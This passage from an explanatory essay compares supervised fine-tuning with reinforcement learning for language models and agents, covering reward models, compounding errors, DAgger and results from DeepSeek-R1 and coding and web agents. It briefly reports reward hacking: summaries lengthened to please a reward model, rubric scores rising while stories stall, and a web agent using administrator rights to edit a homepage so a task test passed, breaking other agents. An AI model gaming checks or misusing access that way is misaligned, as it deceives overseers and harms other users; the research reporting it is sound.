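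These factors may still contribute. Swamy and colleagues argue only that they don't account for the whole difference.

The remaining explanation is the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, whereas producing one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. The rule for checking is simpler, so a model should need fewer examples to learn it. Once the reward model has learned a simple rule, RL only has to search behaviours that would be best under some simple rule, while direct training has to search every possible behaviour.

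If this is right, the advantage should disappear when checking an answer is as hard as producing one. To test this, the researchers first asked for two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, and the two-stage method gained at most about one percentage point. They then replaced human preference with a score for how many words a summary shared, in order, with a particular reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference summary to apply this score, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The reward model gave no improvement on this score, although further direct training still raised it slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

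Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the writing model picked out good summaries almost as well as one just as large as it. This suggests that judging these summaries is simpler than writing them.

This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because its predictions could have failed. But shortening a summary to two words changes many things besides the difficulty of checking, and the models were small. Both methods tested in the experiments also use comparisons, and neither was tested against good demonstrations, so the results support the case against SFT only by analogy.

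A method called SPIN creates comparisons without human rankings by training a model to prefer each demonstration to an answer the model has just written. Swamy and colleagues prove that in a simple version of SPIN, the average update is the same as in SFT. The updates against the model's own answers cancel out on average because SPIN treats good and bad ones alike. To gain something from its own answers, the model needs a judge that can tell which ones are better.

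### Turning rankings into demonstrations

A practical objection to the argument for comparisons is that developers can also use rankings for SFT. They can have a model write many answers to a prompt, keep the best and use it as a demonstration, so nobody has to write an ideal answer. Developers call this rejection sampling.

How much this helps depends on the number of answers and the quality of the judge. Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve. With a perfect judge, the best of 16 answers will on average lie 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge's scores are only correlated with quality, the gain shrinks in proportion:

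average gain = correlation × average gain with a perfect judge

| Answers per prompt | Perfect judge | Judge with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with answer quality picks the better of two random answers only two thirds of the time. Even so, the answer that judge scores highest out of 16 would on average be better than about 81% of the model's answers.

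People can only pick a good answer if the model writes one, and an answer four standard deviations above the mean turns up only about once in 32,000 tries. Fine-tuning on the top-ranked answers should improve the model's average answer, and the developer can then sample and select again.

Meta did this with Llama 2, using only rejection sampling for the first four versions it trained on human preferences. The largest model generated several answers to each prompt, and the developers fine-tuned on the one the reward model scored highest. They added a standard RL algorithm only after the fourth version. *Llama 2* notes that repeating the cycle makes the two methods more similar, since the model keeps training on new answers of its own.

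The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, apparently because it had trained only on the best answers from the version before it. The developers then added back the best answers from earlier rounds. This seems to have fixed the problem, though they give no figures.

People can also improve the candidates without writing them. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people commented on 100 summaries, a model rewrote the summaries using the comments, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the best rewrites. Human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, so it roughly matched human writers even though people had written only comments. For a model fine-tuned on the first drafts, the figure was 44%. The margins of error were about 5 points, so the gain over first drafts is uncertain.

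Selection also keeps the model fairly close to the original. Stiennon and colleagues give the KL divergence between the best of n answers and the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.84 for n = 16. When they compared best-of-n with RL at the same average reward, people judged the summaries about equally good, but RL had moved the model further. If distance predicts forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues argue, this is a reason to try selection first.

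Fine-tuning on winning answers wastes some information. The model learns to reproduce the whole winning answer, including any faults it shares with the losing ones, and never trains on those. DPO uses both winning and losing answers, so it can concentrate on the differences. Still, if people can't write the best answer, that only rules out SFT on their own writing, because they can choose answers for the model to train on instead.

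### When the judge is wrong

All of these methods depend on the judge, and people often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed on 73% of comparisons. If one answer in each pair is better, and judges make independent mistakes at the same rate, each judge is right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). Averaging helps with independent mistakes. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, taking the majority view of three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

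Mistakes that judges share are more dangerous because adding judges doesn't remove them. Reward models can also add their own biases. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model chose it only 63% of the time. A model trained against such a judge can raise its score by writing more.

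Researchers call this over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models to optimise an early reward model's score increasingly strongly. The summaries improved at first, but then people began to like them less even as the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The table of selection gains doesn't account for this, because it uses the same correlation between the judge's scores and quality however extreme the answers are. Its figures for large numbers of answers are therefore the least reliable.

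Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the goal. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this, because people could rank the odd behaviour lower once it appeared. Meta likewise collected comparisons every week, using answers from its latest models.

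Written criteria don't solve the problem. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) studied it in short fiction. The paper first showed that even small models can recognise better stories than they usually write, a difference called the generation-verification gap. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose the best of several stories they had written, and GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the larger model.

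But when the researchers trained a model against a fixed list of criteria, its scores rose steadily while the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. They then had a frozen copy of the original model compare stories in pairs, and added a new criterion every 100 steps. Each new criterion received half the total weight, so a trick that satisfied only the old ones was no longer enough for a high score. On one fiction benchmark, the model trained this way won 74% of comparisons with the original model, while the one trained on the fixed list won 58%. GPT-5.2 judged those comparisons and might share some biases with the model, but human readers also preferred the new model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time.

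For some work, even recognising the better answer is hard. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a test of whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the test includes only judgments in which they felt strongly confident, which left 92 pairs. On these, humans agreed an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time.

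With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing. If it is right 60% of the time on random pairs, its correlation with the researchers' judgment is about 0.31, and its top choice from 16 proposals would be, on average, only 0.55 standard deviations better than a random one. It would probably do worse on ordinary pairs, because the test leaves out pairs that people were unsure about.

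The human figure is also for pairs on which people felt confident, after discussion. It measures agreement about which proposal looks better, but a proposal that looks better may still lead to worse research.

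## When success is known only after a chain of actions

Booking a flight or fixing a bug takes many actions, and it may not be clear until the end whether they were the right ones. This can make training harder in several ways.

A web agent (a model that operates a browser) might open the wrong page. The expert never opened that page, so no demonstration shows how to get back. This makes the agent's next action more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this compounding errors.

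A coding agent might edit a file and see the tests fail twenty steps later. The failure doesn't show which step caused it, a problem known as credit assignment.

A model might advise a patient to put off an operation. It may take a year to find out whether that was good advice, which is too late for most training.

A long task is not automatically a reason to prefer RL, because long tasks cause problems for both methods. Compounding errors mainly affect SFT, because RL trains the model in the situations its own actions lead to. RL is mainly affected by credit assignment and delay, which matter less in SFT because a demonstration gives an action for every step without waiting for the outcome.

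### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step of a 100-step task. It gets through without any errors 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If each error costs only its own step, as when the agent reads 100 separate invoices, it loses one step on average. If an error also ruins every later step, the average loss is much larger:

steps lost = sum over t = 1 to 100 of (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37

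(Both results are 37 by coincidence.) When an error ruins every step after it, the loss also grows faster than the length of the task. The agent loses 0.53 steps on average over 10 steps and 1.97 over 20, nearly four times as many. Doubling the length gives the agent about twice as many chances to go wrong, and each error ruins about twice as many steps.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version of this result. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

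expected cost of the copy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

Here ε is the copy's error rate in the situations the expert got into. In the example, T²ε is 100, the full length of the task, so the formula is pessimistic. But on some tasks the number of extra mistakes does grow with the square of the length. A developer who tests an agent on held-out demonstrations measures only ε, so an agent that scores 99% can still fail often in use.

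In an early use of behaviour cloning, Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a vehicle in the 1980s. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied driving in a video game where a kart races along a track that floats in space. A simple program learned to copy a person's steering. Training it on more of the person's laps did not make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to get back from the edge.

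The same thing happened in *Super Mario Bros.* The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The copy often got stuck against an obstacle because the expert's demonstrations included no examples from that position.

### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
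2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the existing data, retrain the model and repeat from step 2.

With about 1,000 new examples per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. The Mario program also learned to get past obstacles and travelled about 3,000 units on stages around 4,250 units long.

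How much DAgger can help depends on whether mistakes can be corrected, a property later researchers call recoverability. Its guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in situations the model's own actions lead to. If the kart drifts and an expert could straighten it within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If one wrong turn ruins the rest of the race, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

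DAgger needs an expert throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible. For language models, a stronger model can often be that expert. On-policy distillation, described earlier, works in much the same way, since the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

### Why longer tasks may not need more demonstrations

For models trained with the ordinary SFT loss, the quadratic result doesn't imply that copying needs far more demonstrations as tasks get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, where they call this loss the log loss.

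In their setting, an expert performs the whole task n times, and training picks the best fit from a set of candidate policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and |Π| is the number of candidates. The total reward for a run lies between 0 and R. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

expert's average reward − copy's average reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

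The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose there are a million candidates, the reward for success is 1, and δ is 0.05. The right-hand side is then about 140/n, so 1,400 demonstrations are enough to get within 0.1 of the expert, whether the task has 10 steps or 1,000. A neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so these figures only illustrate the formula.

The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. Until the copy first disagrees with the expert, both are in the same situation, so the chance that the copy leaves the expert's path equals the chance that it would disagree somewhere along one of the expert's own runs. Even if the copy gets no reward after that, it loses at most R.

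Demonstrations rule out bad candidates at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the chain. A candidate that would leave the expert's path in 10% of runs has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of agreeing with 100 complete demonstrations. With more candidates, ruling out all the bad ones takes more demonstrations.

This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's formula, which takes the error rate per step as given. To stay on the expert's path in 90% of runs, a copy can make an error about once in 1,000 steps on a 100-step task, but only about once in 10,000 steps on a 1,000-step task. Foster and colleagues show that the same number of demonstrations can be enough to reach either error rate.

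The result requires the model to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If each step had its own separate rule, the number of candidates would grow with the length of the task. The number of demonstrations needed to get within a fixed distance of the expert then grows as follows, where H is the number of steps:

| Expert and model | One reward for the whole task | A reward of up to 1 at each step |
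|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | No growth | In proportion to H |
| Deterministic expert, separate rule for each step | In proportion to H | In proportion to H² |
| Expert who sometimes chooses at random, shared parameters | No growth | In proportion to H² at worst |

The growth in the first row comes only from the larger total reward. As a share of that total, the shortfall is the same for long and short tasks.

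Experts who choose at random are harder to copy. For them, the main part of the shortfall is of order

√(σ² × log|Π| / n)

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the reward still to come. It closely resembles the heterogeneity that Setlur and colleagues used for mathematics solutions. Halving this part of the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert. If no single action changes the future reward by much, the H² in the table becomes H.

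Recoverability matters less than the older theory suggested. DAgger's guarantee in this setting is of order μH × log|Π| / n, where μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. With a reward at each step and μ around 1, this guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can do better on every such problem, even if it can query the expert during training.

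DAgger can still do better than plain copying on particular problems. In one constructed example, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action corrects any mistake. A model trained by plain copying has to learn the complicated rule, while one trained with DAgger only has to learn the correction.

The most doubtful assumption is realizability, which means that one of the candidates behaves exactly like the expert. It fails for the model that copied a doctor without seeing the scan. It probably also fails for the Mario program, because the expert could look inside the game and simulate the future, while the copy used a simple formula based on the screen. If even the best candidate makes occasional errors, the resulting loss can again grow with the length of the task.

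Foster and colleagues tested the theory on tasks of different lengths. They gave the copy the same kind of network as the expert so that realizability held. Between 50 and 500 steps, length made little difference for a simulated walking robot, and copies of an expert at the Atari game *BeamRider* did slightly better on longer runs. Performance fell slightly with length in a simple driving game, and fell clearly when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. The theory allows for the drop on the bracket task because longer strings need a more complicated rule. An older loss, squared error, worked about as well as the log loss for the robot and the driving game, so the experiments don't show that the log loss itself prevents compounding errors.

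### Text and the outside world

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that errors must build up in any model trained to predict the next token. The 100-step calculation seems to support them, but it assumes that the error rate is fixed and that the model cannot recover from a mistake. Foster and colleagues think that when errors do build up, it is more likely because the model has not learned its task well enough.

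When a model writes text, only the text changes, so the model doesn't have to learn how its surroundings will react. It can also write "that's wrong" and start again, which only makes the text longer.

A browser returns pages that the agent didn't write. If the agent enters an invalid date, it gets an error message that may not appear in any demonstration. If it orders the wrong item, it can't cancel the order just by writing "that's wrong". Foster and colleagues' theorem applies to browsers as well as text, but it is harder to be sure that browser demonstrations contain what the model needs.

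Ross and colleagues' third experiment suggests how much this can matter. Their program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter to help with the next. That guess was the only part of the input its own mistakes could change. With plain supervised training, the program got 83.6% of letters right. DAgger raised this to 85.5%, a much smaller improvement than in the driving game.

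The difference is one of degree, since a long piece of reasoning can also go wrong early. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between training a model to reach useful situations more often and training it to act better in them. Demonstrations of a perfect run teach a model how to act in good situations, but not how to get back to them.

### Demonstrations of recovery

An obvious response is to demonstrate recovery from mistakes too. Foster and colleagues mention a method from robotics that adds noise while the expert is acting. If the software sometimes nudges the kart towards the edge, the person has to steer it back, and the recording shows how. For a web agent, a developer could start some demonstrations on the wrong page.

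Even imperfect recovery helps a lot. Suppose the agent still makes errors 1% of the time when it is on course, but has some chance of getting back at each later step:

| After an error | Average steps lost out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The agent never recovers | 37 |
| A 1 in 20 chance of recovering at each step | 14 |
| A 1 in 4 chance of recovering at each step | 3.7 |
| The error costs only its own step | 1 |

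If an expert opens the wrong page during a demonstration and then goes back, ordinary SFT also trains the model to open the wrong page. The developer should leave the mistaken action out of the loss and keep the correction in.

Choosing which mistakes to include is also hard. The copy got stuck when Mario was pressed against an obstacle, a situation that random nudges might never have produced. DAgger finds these situations by letting the model act. A developer who can't keep an expert on hand could at least run the first version of the agent, see where it fails, and collect demonstrations that start there.

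### Learning from the agent's own actions

An agent can also learn what its mistakes lead to without an expert or a reward. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from the situations in expert demonstrations. The model proposes several alternatives to the expert's action in each situation, and the software tries them and records what happens next.

These records have two uses. In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the result of each action, such as the error message that follows an invalid date, and then goes through ordinary SFT. Developers often leave such messages out of the loss, as in *SWE-Master* (2026), a project to train coding agents. In self-reflection, the model sees the results of its own action and the expert's, explains why the expert's was better, and then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action.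 For a shopper with a $20 budget, the explanation might be that the $30 red shirt costs too much and the $15 blue one meets every requirement.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods with three small models in eight environments, and both beat plain SFT every time. These are some of the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Environment | SFT | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
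| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| TravelPlanner (planning a trip) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Tau-Bench (using tools for a customer) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Self-reflection helped most when a plan had to satisfy many constraints, as in TravelPlanner. In WebShop, the new methods did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than SFT did with all of them. They also helped when test conditions differed from the training data, with implicit world modelling raising the success rate in ALFWorld from 63.3% to 78.1%.

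The benefit seems to come from seeing the results of alternative actions. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, training on those explanations lowered the WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%. DPO, trained to prefer the expert's action over the model's own, reached 53.1% before training became unstable and collapsed.

Self-reflection relies on the expert's action being better than the alternatives. When the model tried many alternatives, some of them also led to success, and the method worked best with only two to four. Both methods also need an environment where the agent can try a wrong action and then return to where it was. A copy of a shop's website allows this, but on the real site the agent might buy the wrong item.

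### Finding the step that mattered

SFT mostly avoids the problem of credit assignment. *PACT* (2026), a paper on agents that use tools, points out that demonstrations give the model feedback throughout a run but train it to follow the expert rather than to improve the results of its own runs. SFT also teaches the model to copy any unnecessary steps the expert took.

RL has to work out which actions helped. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. In SWE-Master's version, each attempt gets this score:

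score = its own reward − average reward of the other attempts

Suppose the model makes four attempts to fix a bug, and one passes the tests. The successful attempt scores 1, and each failed one scores −⅓. Training makes every action in the successful attempt more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely. A failed attempt may have found the right file, read the right function and made one bad edit, but all three actions get the same penalty. With enough attempts, the penalty for finding the right file tends to be offset, because successful attempts also find it and get credit for it. But if all four attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that fixes a bug 5% of the time will fail all four attempts 81% of the time.

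A reward given only at the end can also leave good work unrewarded. Early in SWE-Master's RL training, about 20% of runs reached their time or length limit before the agent submitted a fix, so they received no reward. The agent kept writing and changing tests instead of submitting, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. The developers checked the unfinished runs and found that about 24% had already fixed the bug. They then had the software submit the agent's current code when a run reached its limit, and gave half the usual reward if that code worked.

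Another approach is to judge the steps along the way. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) trains a coding agent using a model that scores the agent's progress against written criteria. The agent solved 63.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and other issues from open-source software, compared with 61.4% for SWE-Master. The two projects used different base models, so the scoring may not explain the difference. Judging steps also brings back the problem of wrong judgments, because an agent can learn to look as if it is making progress when it isn't.

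### SFT and RL on web and software tasks

Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, compared SFT, RL and a combination of the two. The demonstrations were successful runs by Llama 3.3 70B, and the student was Llama 3.1 8B. MiniWoB++ has 30 short web tasks that a good agent can finish in 2 to 5 steps. WorkArena has 33 office tasks, such as ordering equipment, that take 3 to 10. The researchers tested the agents on new versions of tasks from training and on tasks they had never seen:

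| Model | MiniWoB++, familiar tasks | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, familiar tasks | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| RL alone | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| SFT alone | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

SFT alone beat RL alone in every column, even though success became clear only after several actions. On the familiar WorkArena tasks, RL alone achieved nothing, probably because the untrained student succeeded too rarely to learn from its successes. Zhang and colleagues also found that RL without prior supervised training gave the worst results in all three environments where they tried it.

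RL after SFT helped most on MiniWoB++, where the student overtook its teacher on familiar tasks. On new WorkArena tasks, RL added only 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The trained agents never solved 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks, which Vattikonda and colleagues attribute to the teacher's limitations and to rewards that were too rare. They ran 1,370 training configurations and reported results from the best ones, so a developer who tries only a few settings may do worse.

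The researchers also saw agents find shortcuts during long training runs. In the equipment-ordering task, an agent with administrator rights edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form. This met the test for success, but the change stayed in place and caused other agents to fail.

Software tasks involve much longer chains of actions. SWE-Master fine-tuned two models on about 60,000 successful runs and then used RL, with up to 150 turns per run. RL raised the larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4%, and the smaller model's from 27.6% to 33.4%. The larger model's gain amounts to 18 of 500 problems, so some of it could be chance. Before fine-tuning, the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, scored only 6.2% (in a different agent framework), so SFT probably accounts for most of its improvement.

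RL's advantage almost disappeared when the agents had eight attempts per problem and a separate model chose among them. The SFT model then solved 70.2% of the problems and the RL model 70.8%. RL therefore seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at fixing bugs it could already fix some of the time, which Li and Liu would call elicitation.

SWE-Master did not include a model trained by RL alone, but it lists results from other projects that started from Qwen3-32B. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reached 52.6% using only SFT, while two projects that used only RL reached 42.2% and 39.4%. The projects had different data and computing budgets, so the comparison is rough.

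These results also suggest that agents recover from many of their errors. SWE-Master's final model averaged 111 turns per problem. If every error were fatal and equally likely at each turn, a success rate of 61.4% would mean only about one error in 230 turns. A coding agent almost certainly makes mistakes more often than that, but it can run the tests, see that they fail and try again.

### When the outcome takes months

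RL is much less practical when it takes months to find out whether an action worked. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes more than 100 rounds of RL, and each round normally needs results from the latest version of the model. If the reward depended on patients' health a year later, 100 rounds would take a century. Following more patients at once would give each round more data but wouldn't shorten the wait.

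Credit assignment also becomes harder, because over a year a patient may see other doctors, change medicines or ignore the advice, and many illnesses improve by themselves.

A developer could use a quicker measure, such as blood pressure after a month or a doctor's rating of the advice. RL would then improve the model's score on that measure, which is useful only as far as the measure predicts the patient's health. As with reward models, training too hard on an imperfect measure can make the real results worse.

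Fine-tuning a model only on the advice that preceded good outcomes in old medical records can teach it to recommend the wrong treatment. Suppose doctors told 100 patients with mild injuries to rest, and 90 recovered. They operated on 100 patients with severe injuries, and 40 recovered. If the notes given to the model don't show how severe the injuries were, a model trained on all 200 cases recommends rest half the time, while one trained only on the 130 recoveries recommends it 69% of the time. Filtering increases the share of rest recommendations because the patients who rested had milder injuries, and it would do so even if none of the severely injured patients could have recovered without surgery.

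Adding the severity to the prompt would fix this example, but doctors also act on things they never write down. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments by chance, but it means waiting for outcomes again. Once a trial has finished, experts can write demonstrations from its results, and SFT can start immediately. For advice that nobody has tested yet, there may be no reliable demonstrations to copy and no reward to train on.

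## Using demonstrations together with rewards

Vattikonda and colleagues got their best web agents by doing SFT first and then RL, and most strong models have been trained with both. A developer who has demonstrations and a usable reward often has to decide how much SFT to do before RL. A model that gets too little may never succeed at the task, which leaves RL nothing to reinforce, while one that gets too much may start RL with a good score but improve little from there.

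### Getting the first successes

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training models with GRPO, the form of RL that compares several attempts at the same task. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and scored each answer like this:

score = (its reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If one answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful answer scores 3.87 and each of the others scores −0.26. The model learns nothing from a question if every answer fails, as with SWE-Master, or if every answer succeeds.

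Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries. The chance of at least one success in 16 tries is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.0016, so only about one prompt in 600 yields any success. Other success rates give very different results:

| Success rate on every prompt | Prompts with both successes and failures among 16 answers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
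| 99% | 15% |

If SFT raises the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 5%, the model still fails 95% of the time, but useful prompts become about 350 times as common.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much the starting rate matters. They used RL to train models to write a particular line from a film, with a reward only for the complete line. They also gave a copy of each model some SFT beforehand, with the line in a fifth of the examples. These are the rates at which the models wrote the line:

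| Model | No SFT, before RL | No SFT, after RL | With SFT, before RL | With SFT, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

RL worked for every model after SFT, but without SFT it worked only for Qwen2-7B, which already wrote the line about once in 28 tries. There doesn't seem to be a fixed starting success rate above which RL works, though. In a second experiment, on a single AIME problem, a Qwen model started at a similar rate, 3.9%, and reached only 10.2%.

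A more detailed reward can partly replace SFT. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for five steps of the AIME solution, the same model reached 92.2%. They conclude that RL with a detailed, accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. But when they first trained the model to avoid the correct solution, it never got the right answer again, even with partial credit. Partial credit also requires someone who knows the steps, and that person can often write a demonstration.

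Developers can also mix the two methods within a single solution. Jiang and colleagues describe a method that gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and has it write the rest. The method applies SFT to the expert's part and RL to the model's. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, the model gets each step right half the time, so it needs about a million attempts to complete the task once. If the expert supplies the first 16 steps, the model finishes correctly about once in 16 attempts.

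### What RL achieved without demonstrations

DeepSeek tested what RL could achieve alone. It trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the required markers.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of AIME 2024 problems, up from 15.6% at the start of training. During training, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it had not been trained on demonstrations of how to do so. The starting rate of 15.6% gave RL plenty of correct answers to reinforce.

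R1-Zero's output was hard to use, however. Its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also worse than the base model at following instructions, scoring 46.6% on the IF-Eval test compared with the base model's 58.6%.

To make a more usable model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with SFT on a few thousand demonstrations, which it called cold-start data. It made these largely from R1-Zero's own answers. It sampled several solutions to each problem, kept correct and readable ones, and had another model rewrite them in the language of the question. People checked the results. DeepSeek then did RL, more SFT on a broader set of tasks, and a final round of RL:

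| Test | R1-Zero | After first SFT | After first RL | After more SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Answers preferred by a judge (AlpacaEval) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Editing code (Aider-Polyglot) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |

The first demonstrations made the model much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but worse at mathematics, where it scored 59.0%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small size of the dataset, and RL then recovered most of the difference. The score was still far above the 15.6% at which R1-Zero began, so the demonstrations passed on much of what RL had discovered. To reduce language mixing, DeepSeek used both the demonstrations and a reward for using the right language. The reward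 slightly lowered the model's performance on other measures.

In early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, RL didn't meaningfully improve performance on AIME, and the models repeated themselves as their answers became longer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of RL, but 72.6% when trained with SFT on answers from R1 instead. SFT was the better choice for the smaller model because a much larger model had already learned good solutions through RL.

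### What the demonstrations contribute

Sometimes the demonstrations only need to teach a format. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, trained OLMo 2 1B on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, after different kinds of SFT. Some of their demonstrations were trivial sums with wrong answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26, set out in the format the model was supposed to use. The scores are the share of problems the model solved at least once in two tries:

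| SFT before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| About 7,000 correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| 8 sums with correct answers | 60.9% |
| 8 sums with wrong answers | 69.3% |

The eight wrong sums probably taught the model where to write its reasoning and answer, since they can't have taught it arithmetic. That would have let RL reward answers the model could already find. The gap between the last two rows suggests that the results depend partly on chance, but every kind of SFT beat no SFT by at least 25 points.

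The researchers also put errors into the GSM8K solutions in 360 different ways. When every solution contained an error, the average score after SFT fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. After RL, the average was again about 60%.

Models also need to learn the output format for other tasks before RL can begin. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that when agents were trained with RL to search for information, without SFT, more of their output was badly formatted or cut short.

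The content of the demonstrations matters more when the model doesn't already have a good method. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied this in *Select and Improve* using arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10, as hours do on a clock. They renamed the numbers so that a small Qwen model couldn't rely on what it had learned before.

In some problems the model had to find the result of several operations on a known starting number, and in others it had to find the starting number from a known result. For example, if multiplying a number by 4 and adding 3 gives 7, what is the number? A model can work backward, subtracting 3 and dividing by 4 to get 1, or work forward, building the equation 4x + 3 = 7 and solving it at the end. Both methods can solve both kinds of problem, but it is easier to work forward from a known start and backward from a known result.

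The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model on problems with two to five operations. The demonstrations worked only forward for one version, only backward for another, and in a random mix of both for the third. They then used RL on problems with either two to five or six to nine operations. These are the scores on the longer problems:

| Training | Forward only | Backward only | Both methods |
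|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.0% | 24.5% | 47.0% |
| SFT, then RL on short problems | 48.0% | 18.4% | 60.0% |
| SFT, then RL on long problems | 58.3% | 50.8% | 95.7% |

During RL, the model that had seen both methods learned to choose the right one for each kind of problem in about 40 training steps. The other models had only one method to use. Even after RL, the forward-only model solved just 11% of the long problems that asked for a starting number.

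RL also made a method more reliable, but only when the RL problems were harder than the demonstrations. After SFT, the backward-only model solved 38.9% of long problems that asked for a starting number. Its score rose to 96.0% with RL on long problems but fell to 25.6% with RL on short ones.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues call these two effects strategy selection and strategy improvement. They never saw RL invent a new strategy. When they asked models to solve several linked problems, RL helped only if the demonstrations had included linked problems. They acknowledge that other researchers have seen RL teach models to combine skills, so the limit may depend on the task.

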